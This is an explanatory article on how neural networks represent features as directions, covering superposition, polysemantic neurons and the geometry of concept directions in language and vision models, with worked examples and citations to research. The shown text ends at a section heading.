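# How Neural Networks Store and Combine Features in Their Internal Representations

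## Features, directions and overlap: the basic ideas

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or codes for the words of a sentence, and passes it through a chain of layers, each of which turns one list into another. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the incoming numbers and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each resulting number is the output of one *neuron*. The outputs of a layer's m neurons form its *activation vector* for that input, which is a point in m-dimensional space.

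These vectors contain the information a network has extracted from its input, such as that a sentence is in French or mentions a dog. The usual working assumption is that such properties, called *features*, correspond to directions in the vector space, and that an input's vector is a sum of the directions of the features present.

Most current research on this concerns transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the *residual stream*. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay it out, each layer holds two modules. An attention module carries information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each position's vector on its own. Both add their output to the stream. Leaving out some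 rescaling steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

No module overwrites anything, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier modules have added. The MLP has an inner layer of its own, usually much wider than the stream:

MLP(h) = V · ReLU(U·h + b) + c

In a transformer, the term "neurons" usually refers to the entries of the MLP's inner layer after the ReLU. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the residual stream's coordinates shouldn't be called neurons. If we multiply all the vectors in the stream by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that read from it, the network computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate now means something else. This generally fails inside the MLP because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The inner layer's axes are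 therefore special, and the layer is said to have a *privileged basis*.

### The additive model

Suppose a layer represents d features. For a given input, feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero if the feature is absent, and it has a fixed direction wᵢ, a vector of m numbers. The additive model is then

h = f₁·w₁ + f₂·w₂ + … + f_d·w_d

or h = Wf for short, where the directions are the columns of the matrix W. The features themselves can be wildly complicated functions of the input (there is nothing linear about recognising a dog). Only the step from feature values to activation vector is linear. One part of a transformer has this form by construction: an MLP's output is the sum of the columns of V, each scaled by the activation of one neuron, plus a constant.

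The simplest method to try for getting a value back out is an inner product, which means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

A layer with two dimensions might represent "is in French" with direction w₁ = (1, 0) and "mentions a dog" with direction w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53 degrees. An input with feature values f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1 gives h = 2w₁ + w₂ = (2.6, 0.8). The inner product of h with w₁ is 2.6, but the true value of f₁ is 2. The extra 0.6 comes from the dog feature, and this kind of error is called *interference*. The error is larger for the dog feature, because the inner product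 of h with w₂ is 2.2 and the true value of f₂ is 1.

The *Gram matrix* G = WᵀW contains all these overlaps. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of wᵢ with wⱼ, so in the example the two rows of G are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Reading every feature along its own direction returns Gf, and the off-diagonal entries produce the errors. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, G has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every reading is exact. Elhage and colleagues plot this matrix to see how a small trained network has arranged its features.

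Overlap alone does not destroy information. In the example, reading French along (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the dog direction, gives exactly 2. Problems start when a third feature is added in the same plane. An m-dimensional space has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so once d exceeds m, some pair must overlap and G no longer has an inverse that would undo the mixing. *Superposition* means storing features along overlapping directions from which their values can still be recovered, typically with more features than dimensions. It works only under certain conditions, which need separate treatment.

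### The linear representation hypothesis

The additive model is an assumption about trained networks that grew out of work on word embeddings, which give each word in a vocabulary a fixed vector learned from the words that tend to appear around it. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". That suggests a male-to-female direction that shifts many words in the same way. Such arithmetic is less reliable than this famous example implies. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, scored 75% on one set of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

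Work on ambiguous words came closer to the additive model. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied how a single vector represents a word with several senses, such as "tie", which can mean a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that the vector is a weighted sum of the vectors the senses would have if each were a separate word, with each sense weighted by its share of the word's occurrences. Their proof relies on a simplified statistical model of how text is generated, so they also tested the claim by merging random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and comparing the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. For GloVe, the average cosine similarity between the resulting and predicted vectors was 0.91 with a thousand merged pairs and 0.77 with thirty thousand.

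Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the vector for "tie", so knowing that it is a sum is not enough to find its parts. Arora and colleagues got around this by fitting the whole vocabulary at once, looking for about 2,000 shared directions such that each word vector is approximately a combination of only a few of them. A clothing direction then has to work for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie", which is enough to identify it. This technique is called sparse coding, and the sparse dictionaries now used on language models developed from it.

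Elhage and colleagues extended the idea to the inner layers of networks in general, and the name *linear representation hypothesis* spread from there. (Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.) Part of Elhage and colleagues' argument is that linear features are easy for a network to produce and use. A neuron's weighted sum already measures how well its input matches a template, so a layer naturally produces graded values along directions. A neuron in the next layer can then pick up a feature in a single step if its weights point the right way, whereas a tangled nonlinear code would take further layers to decode. This is a good reason to expect many linear features, but it doesn't guarantee that a network uses nothing else.

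The claim that features are directions has a *weak* version, that some of the features a network uses are directions, and a *strong* version, that all of them are. The strong version looks false, since several language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, and such curved representations don't reduce to one direction per day. The weak version has plenty of support. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists linear representations of sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and the state of a board game, among others. But they object that the weak version can hardly be false, because it only claims that some features are directions. Each success covers one feature in one model at one layer, and may not carry over to another. For example, in the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, whose names often occur together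 in text, but none between companies and their chief executives, whose names seldom do.

A more careful statement of the hypothesis fixes the list of properties in advance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a version in which a layer satisfies the hypothesis for a given list if each property has a direction and the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its property, approximately equals the activation vector on the inputs in question. The same layer can therefore satisfy the hypothesis for one list of properties but not another.

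### Polysemantic neurons

This geometry would be unnecessary if each feature had its own neuron. Some features do, such as curves, which have neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect little else, as far as anyone can tell. But researchers kept finding *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions vision neurons that fire on both poetry and dice. It also describes an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the neuron's variation.

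Superposition would account for this. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to double up. The inference does not run backwards, though, and an example from Shi and colleagues shows why. Put two features on the two axes of a two-neuron layer, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Each neuron carries one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The neurons now hold

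neuron 1 = 0.71·f₁ − 0.71·f₂

neuron 2 = 0.71·f₁ + 0.71·f₂

Both neurons respond to both features, so someone who inspected them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the features still don't overlap, because overlap depends on the angles between their directions, and a rotation preserves lengths and angles. The Gram matrix is unchanged, with zeros off the diagonal, and the inner product of the activation vector with (0.71, 0.71) returns f₁ without interference. The neurons look mixed because the feature directions don't line up with the coordinate axes.

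One might object that ReLU gives a network a reason to line features up with neurons, so that such rotations ought not to occur inside an MLP. The LessWrong post has two replies. If features are rare, two of them seldom appear together, so training gets little signal to pull them apart, and noise or other pressures can win. The task itself may also call for mixtures. A natural way for a small ReLU network to multiply x by y is to approximate (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and subtract. Its neurons then respond to both inputs, although there are only two quantities and nothing is short of room. (The post grants that this doesn't explain the more glaring cases, and its author suspects that superposition causes a substantial fraction of them.)

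Researchers now disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role. The essay attributes the early evidence for superposition to misread circuits and poor tools. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, then measured only one model, the related Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% increase in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their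 neurons per token but a larger number of them. The biggest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by what it adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps to produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their output, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

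Even if each neuron represented a single feature, the directions that neurons add to the residual stream would still overlap. The residual stream is usually narrower than the MLP's inner layer, so the columns of V, each scaled by one neuron, outnumber the stream's dimensions and cannot all be orthogonal.

### What counts as a feature

The John neuron is awkward because "feature" has no agreed definition. People use the word for at least three things: a property humans can name, a variable the network itself uses, and a direction some method has found.

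The variables a network stores can differ from the concepts a person would name first. In a 2023 experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts trained to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while readouts for "mine" against "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. The network evidently did not store black and white as its variables. A network may also store variables that nobody has named yet. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and might well rely on some chemical pattern that chemists haven't described.

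Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, because it would include "cat plus car", which does not seem to be a feature in the way that "cat" and "car" do. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues count a structure in activation space as a feature only if it predicts a concept and changing it changes the behaviour associated with that concept.

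From here on, a *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone can name it. It has a value for each input, and the vector that represents it is its *feature direction*. Methods for finding features return candidates, and it takes further evidence to show that the network represents them. Even if it does, later layers may not use the feature, and testing whether they do requires an intervention.

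Consider now a neuron in the next layer, with weights u. Before its nonlinearity it computes

u·h = f₁(u·w₁) + f₂(u·w₂) + … + f_d(u·w_d)

The neuron receives information about the features only through those inner products. This raises two questions. The first is how features share the space, including which directions are orthogonal, which overlap, and how accurately the feature values can be recovered. The second is how layers combine those values to compute features that no earlier layer had.

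## When feature directions are orthogonal, and what an angle means

Features with orthogonal directions do not interfere with each other. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, even two random directions usually have a cosine near zero. A cosine near zero between two feature directions is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to keep the features apart, although researchers often treat it as a sign of this.

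Pick two vectors of length 1 at random in m dimensions. Each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is zero. The squares of a vector's m entries add up to 1, so each entry has variance 1/m. The cosine between the two vectors is the sum of m products of entries. Each product has mean zero and variance 1/m², so the cosine has mean zero and variance 1/m, and its typical size is 1/√m. In two dimensions this is 0.71. At m = 4,096, the width of the language model LLaMA-2-7B, it is 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

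Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, conclude that cosines have to be clearly smaller than 1/√m before they are evidence of anything beyond chance. The yardstick also works the other way. A cosine of 0.1 looks small, but at m = 4,096 it is more than six times the typical chance value and suggests real overlap. (The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely. Real activations often vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, which raises the baseline, so a better control is to repeat the measurement on meaningless categories or on an untrained network.)

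### The same model with different angles

A second problem with angles is easiest to see at the output of a language model. The model turns the text so far into a context vector λ and has a token vector γ for every token in its vocabulary. The score of a token is the inner product λ·γ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The training loss depends on λ and γ only through these probabilities.

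Now multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the transpose of A's inverse. The new score is

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ·γ

so the model makes exactly the same predictions. The angles, however, can change. Let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and take two token vectors at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A leaves the first where it is and moves the second to (1, 1), so the angle between them is now 45 degrees. A context vector (2, 1) becomes (2, −1). Its scores with the two tokens were 2 and 1, and they still are. A matrix like A is called a shear.

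In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied a matrix A to a hidden layer of trained image classifiers and put the inverse matrix into the layer that takes its output. In a small network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two inputs' activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation. Of the inputs in either set, an average of 72% were in both. In a network trained on small photographs, the cosines changed less, by 0.05, and the neighbours changed by about the same amount as in the digit network. The same transformation changes the Gram matrix of the feature directions from WᵀW to WᵀAᵀAW, so the angles between them can change too.

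*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common statements about directions by the transformations that leave them true. Any invertible matrix preserves the number of dimensions that a set of directions spans and the dimension of the intersection of two subspaces. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles and orthogonality, and rescaling changes lengths.

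Yao and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of vector that people often compare by cosine. A displacement, such as a vector added to an activation to steer the model, transforms by A. A probe, which reads a value through an inner product, transforms by A⁻ᵀ. Under the shear above, a displacement and a probe that both equal (0, 1) become (1, 1) and (0, 1) respectively. Their inner product is still 1, but the angle between them grows from 0 to 45 degrees.

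How much an angle means also depends on where in the network it is measured. An attention module weights tokens using inner products of "query" vectors with "key" vectors, and in standard attention one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys without affecting the output. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines with one another. KeyDiff could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. Angles in the residual stream are less arbitrary. Changing the queries and keys in this way leaves the stream untouched, and most transformers rescale the stream by its overall length before a module reads it. That rescaling is compatible with rotations, which preserve angles, but not with shears.

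Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles between feature directions are facts about those weights. But they ask anyone who generalises from these angles to show that they stay stable across training runs.

### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) respond to the ambiguity by choosing an inner product based on what the concepts mean. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because one word cannot undergo both changes. A *causal inner product* is any inner product that makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

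Orthogonality is therefore part of the definition, but experiments need to test whether a single inner product makes all the separable pairs orthogonal while leaving related concepts at other angles.

Finding one directly would take the directions of about m concepts, so Park and colleagues use an indirect route. They assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us next to nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Readings of separable concepts should then be uncorrelated across the vocabulary. To see what follows, write the inner product as uᵀMv, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the token vectors, and let the columns of C be m separable concept directions, scaled to length 1 under M. Orthogonality means that CᵀMC is the identity matrix. The readings of a token γ are CᵀMγ, and they are uncorrelated if CᵀMΣMC is diagonal. Together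 the two conditions give

Σ = C·D⁻¹·Cᵀ

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries that nothing in the argument determines. Park and colleagues set D to the identity, admitting that they have no principle for doing so, and obtain M = Σ⁻¹:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

This is the same as *whitening* the token vectors (transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction) and then taking ordinary inner products. It also removes the dependence on A. If the token vectors in the two-dimensional example start with covariance equal to the identity, the shear changes Σ to the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), whose inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The sheared vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have inner product zero when computed with this inverse, so they are orthogonal again. But whitening with a different covariance matrix, such as that of the context vectors, would generally give different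 angles, so the inner product is still a choice.

The main tests used LLaMA-2-7B and 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capital cities and translations. Park and colleagues computed a direction for each concept by averaging the differences between token vectors over pairs such as "actor" and "actress". For 26 of the concepts, the differences for held-out pairs aligned with this direction better than those for random word pairs. The exception was thing-to-part, as in "bus" and "seats". Under the estimated causal inner product, the directions for most pairs of concepts were close to orthogonal, while those for related concepts overlapped.

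The overlaps are better evidence than the near-zeros, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal anyway. Under the causal inner product, English-to-French overlapped with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, as it should. The ordinary inner product mostly did not show this overlap, and it gave large overlaps between word frequency and many unrelated concepts. It otherwise worked fairly well on LLaMA-2, but on Gemma-2B it failed to reflect meaning, while the causal inner product still did.

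Park and colleagues also tested the directions by intervening on the model's representations. In theory, multiplying a concept's token-space direction by Σ⁻¹ gives a context-space direction that changes this concept without changing any concept separable from it. Adding the male-to-female vector to the representation of "Long live the" moved "queen" from the fourth most likely next word to the first. Across 15 such contexts, adding the vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". High dimension could partly explain the absence of side effects, but it couldn't explain why "queen" became more likely.

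### Orthogonality in concept hierarchies

Gender has two opposite values, but many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give such concepts vectors with a definite length as well as a direction, and prove that a hierarchy of concepts implies certain right angles under the causal inner product. With each word standing for its concept's vector, the predictions include:

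- animal is orthogonal to mammal − animal
- animal is orthogonal to mammal − bird
- animal − plant is orthogonal to mammal − bird
- animal − organism is orthogonal to mammal − animal

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it, so the two vectors are not themselves orthogonal. The refinement is predicted to be orthogonal to the animal vector because adding the animal vector to a context should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. The log-odds between a mammal word and a bird word change by the inner product of the added vector with the difference of the two token vectors, so that inner product must be zero.

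Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that organizes English words into categories and subcategories. They report that the vectors in Gemma and LLaMA-3 fit the theory.

Golechha and colleagues object that the same geometry appears where no hierarchy exists. They reran the analysis on Gemma-2B with emotion words and found that the directions for joy and sadness were nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They also found the same geometry for five nonsense categories filled with random objects, and for real animal categories with untrained token vectors.

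A version of their main example explains why. With a vocabulary of six letters in a space of six dimensions, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, each of length 1. Suppose a, b and c are "bleggs", a alone is a "lant", b alone is a "nant", and each category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. The blegg vector (a + b + c)/3 has inner product 1/3 with the lant vector and also 1/3 with itself, so blegg is orthogonal to lant − blegg. It is also orthogonal to lant − nant, because its inner product with the nant vector is 1/3 too. The predictions hold even for these made-up categories because they follow from one set of tokens containing another. Real vocabularies have more tokens than the space has dimensions, m, so whitening can only make most token vectors nearly orthogonal, and the predictions then hold up to errors of about 1/√m.

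Lee and colleagues point out that a comparison with random vectors does not support the finding. If we replace the animal vector with a random vector r, then mammal − r is far from orthogonal to r. Their dot product is mammal·r − r·r. The first term is close to zero and the second is not, because r has nonzero length, so the contrast would appear whatever the model had learned.

This criticism shows that these right angles are poor evidence for hierarchies in models, though the hierarchies may still exist. Later work looks for other evidence. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the structure to how often words appear near one another. In both simple word embeddings and language models, the directions of greatest variance separate broad categories first and finer ones later. The paper concludes that hierarchical geometry is real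 but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) does not rely on right angles. It defines a concept as the region where an input scores high enough on several attributes, such as "has feathers" and "lays eggs" for birds, and a narrower concept as a smaller region inside it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers and to multi-token names, such as Babe Ruth, which the 2025 method cannot handle.

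### Why training might produce right angles

The ordinary inner product worked better on LLaMA-2 than one would expect given that A can be chosen freely. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Although the loss is the same for every choice of A, gradient descent behaves differently in different coordinates.

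In their very simple model of language, each token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context fixes some of these concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open, so "king" and "queen" both remain possible.

Jiang and colleagues find two sources of linear directions in this model. The first arises when the odds of "female" against "male" are the same in every context that leaves gender open. The difference between the token vectors for "queen" and "king" then has the same inner product with each of those context vectors as the difference between "woman" and "man". The two differences are therefore parallel, at least within the space that those context vectors span.

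The second source does not need equal odds. When a context fixes gender, tokens of the wrong gender should have probability zero. Probabilities come from exponentials of the scores, so they get close to zero only if the scores are very far apart. Training is therefore a classification problem in which the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and gradient descent on such problems is known to approach the direction with the largest margin. The problem is the same for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender, so the differences within these pairs all turn towards the same direction. If the context vectors can move too, they line up with it.

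Concepts that don't depend on each other produce orthogonal directions. If learning the tense of a sentence doesn't change the odds of "queen" against "king", the resulting change in the context vector must be orthogonal to the difference between the token vectors for "queen" and "king". If each concept also has the same direction in context space and token space, the token-space directions for tense and gender are orthogonal.

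In simulations with three to seven concepts and an equal number of dimensions, token differences for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. Given enough dimensions, different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when they were statistically dependent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the differences grow very long while the inner products between different concepts stay moderate.

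They found a weaker version of the same pattern in LLaMA-2. The proofs cover simplified parts of the training problem, and the one about gradient descent alone starts by holding the context vectors fixed. Lee and colleagues stress that this work and Park and colleagues' work describe only the final layer, so neither justifies assuming that feature directions are orthogonal in a network's middle layers.

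### Generalising to new combinations

A theorem in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) starts from *compositional generalisation*, a network's ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has seen many cats on people should still recognise the person in a picture of a person on a cat.

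Suppose that every image has a value for each of k concepts, such as colour and shape, and that a fixed encoder turns it into a vector. Gradient descent then trains a linear readout for each concept on some of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues impose three requirements:

- *Divisibility*: every combination of values has a region of the space that the readouts assign to it.
- *Transferability*: readouts trained on any admissible set of combinations classify all the others correctly.
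- *Stability*: readouts from different admissible sets give every image the same probabilities.

For concepts with two values each, the theorem covers two choices of admissible sets. The first is all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half the total. The second is all sets of k + 1 combinations made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in exactly one concept. In both cases, the requirements imply that each image's vector is a sum of one vector per concept, and that the shift from changing one concept is orthogonal to the shift from changing any other.

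The proof again relies on margins. If a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. Stability requires all training examples to lie at that smallest distance, so the colour score depends only on colour. Changing the colour must then add the same vector, the colour shift, whatever the shape, and the weights of the colour readout point along this vector. Changing the shape does not change the colour score, so the shape shift is orthogonal to the colour weights and therefore to the colour shift.

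When the directions for two concepts are not at right angles, a readout for one concept can misclassify a combination it wasn't trained on. Suppose a red square is at (0, 0), changing red to blue adds (1, 0), and changing square to circle adds (0.6, 0.8). A colour readout is trained on every combination except the red circle. Its boundary runs halfway between the closest red and blue examples, the squares at (0, 0) and (1, 0), so it lies where the first coordinate is 0.5. The red circle is at (0.6, 0.8), so the readout classifies it as blue. If the shape shift were (0, 0.8) instead, the red circle would be at (0, 0.8) and the readout would classify it correctly.

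This also gives ordinary angles a meaning that they could not get from the output probabilities alone. The margins relevant to gradient descent are defined by the ordinary inner product, so shearing the encoder's output can change how well newly trained readouts generalise, even though the vectors still contain the same information.

Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing encoders come to this geometry. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone, mainly on three datasets that systematically vary concepts such as shape, size, colour and position. They averaged the centred embeddings of all images with a given concept value to get that value's vector. After restricting the embeddings to the directions that linear readouts use and whitening them, they measured how much of the variation sums of these vectors explain.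 The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Encoders with higher percentages were also better at classifying unseen combinations of concept values when their readouts were trained on 10% of all combinations.

The average cosine between shifts of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 between shifts of the same concept. In an untrained encoder the average across concepts was 0.32, so training seems to bring the directions closer to right angles. Random directions would be closer still, since the typical size of the cosine between them is about 1/√m, or 0.036 at m = 768, the width of a common CLIP model.

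The word "requires" in the paper's title is strong, because the theorem is about perfect generalisation from every admissible set, while real encoders generalise partially with partial structure. The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed while the readouts are retrained, but in practice the encoder is trained too, usually only once. The link between structure and accuracy is a correlation across models.

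### Right angles among a few, overlap among many

These results are compatible with superposition, which relies on overlapping directions, because the theorem requires right angles only between concepts that vary independently of each other. If we count each value as a feature, k concepts with n values each give d = nk features, of which exactly k are active in any image. Red and blue never occur together as the colour of one object, so their directions can overlap without interfering with how either is read.

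Uselis and colleagues prove that linear readouts need at least k dimensions to classify every combination, however large n is. In the encoders they measured, an ordered concept such as horizontal position usually fits into four dimensions or fewer, and often two. One of their datasets has 32 horizontal positions, whose directions must overlap heavily in so few dimensions. The space containing those directions can still be nearly orthogonal to the one for colour.

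The language-model results also do not limit how much the remaining features can overlap. Even if the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested were perfectly orthogonal, they would take up only 27 of LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, and thousands of rarer features could overlap in the rest.

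## Superposition: storing more features than dimensions

A layer with more features than dimensions stores them in a useful sense only if some procedure can still get their values back out despite the interference. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, build this into their definition. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

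- *Interference*: every feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
- *Recoverability*: a single decoder estimates every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance ε.

Accuracy here means R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. Perfect recovery gives R² = 1, and always guessing the feature's average value gives R² = 0. A tolerance of ε means R² must be at least 1 − ε for every feature.

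The interference condition excludes the rotated pair of features from the first section, because their directions were at right angles even though the neurons looked mixed. The recoverability condition excludes directions that overlap so much that no decoder can separate them. Since R² is an average over inputs, the definition tolerates large errors on rare inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that a set can meet both conditions with fewer than m features, but the interesting case is a set with more than m.

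### Two features in one dimension

Suppose f₁ and f₂ are independent, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Give them opposite directions in a one-dimensional space, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The activation vector is then a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only f₁ is active, h is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0. If only f₂ is active, h is −1 and the estimates are 0 and 1. Both results are correct. The decoder fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both estimates are 0. This happens with probability p² and causes a squared error of 1 for each feature, so the total expected error is 2p².

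The alternative is to store f₁ alone and always report 0 for f₂, which has an expected error of p. At p = 0.05, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.005 and dropping a feature gives 0.05. Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. (A smarter guess for the dropped feature is its average value, p. That lowers the error to p(1 − p), or 0.0475, and moves the break-even point to p = 1/3.)

Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), or 0.947 at p = 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1, this counts as superposition of two features in one dimension. The ReLU is essential because a linear decoder can't get R² above 1/2 here, however rare the features are.

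### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements without help. They generated artificial inputs in which each of d features is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the d values into m dimensions and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

The decoder takes the inner product of h with each feature direction wᵢ, adds a learned constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average over inputs of

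L = I₁(f₁ − f₁′)² + I₂(f₂ − f₂′)² + … + I_d(f_d − f_d′)²

where the weight Iᵢ is the *importance* of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same if the features are dense, meaning active on most inputs. But in a ReLU model with 20 features and 5 dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, making the features sparser by lowering p led the network to store extra features along overlapping directions. The overlap began among the less important features and gradually spread to the most important ones. The overlapping features first formed *antipodal* pairs, which point in opposite directions as in the example above, and other shapes appeared at lower p. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

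Sparsity matters because when p is very small, almost every input has at most one active feature. If only feature j is active, the decoder's inner product for another feature i is fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), although the correct value is 0. The ReLU turns a negative inner product into 0, so negative overlap does no harm on these inputs. A negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap, but it shrinks the correct readings too. Overlap then does real damage only when two or more features are active at once, which becomes much rarer as p falls. A linear decoder makes an error for every overlap even when a single feature is active, so sparsity doesn't make overlap worthwhile there.

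Elhage and colleagues then mapped which outcome occurs when. They returned to two features in one dimension, varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. The natural candidates are to keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both as an antipodal pair. The yes-or-no features of the earlier example allow a simple version of their calculation. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, dropping the second costs Ip, dropping the first costs p, and sharing costs (1 + I)p². Sharing is therefore cheapest when

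(1 + I)p < min(1, I)

This means p < 0.5 for equally important features and p < 0.09 if one feature is ten times as important as the other. The best arrangement switches abruptly where two of the losses cross. The trained models also showed sharp boundaries, which Elhage and colleagues compare to phase changes in physics, such as ice melting.

The map is incomplete even for this tiny model. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact expected loss for a version without biases. McGrath found another arrangement, in which two important, dense features share nearly the same direction and the network outputs their average for both.

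### Triangles and pentagons

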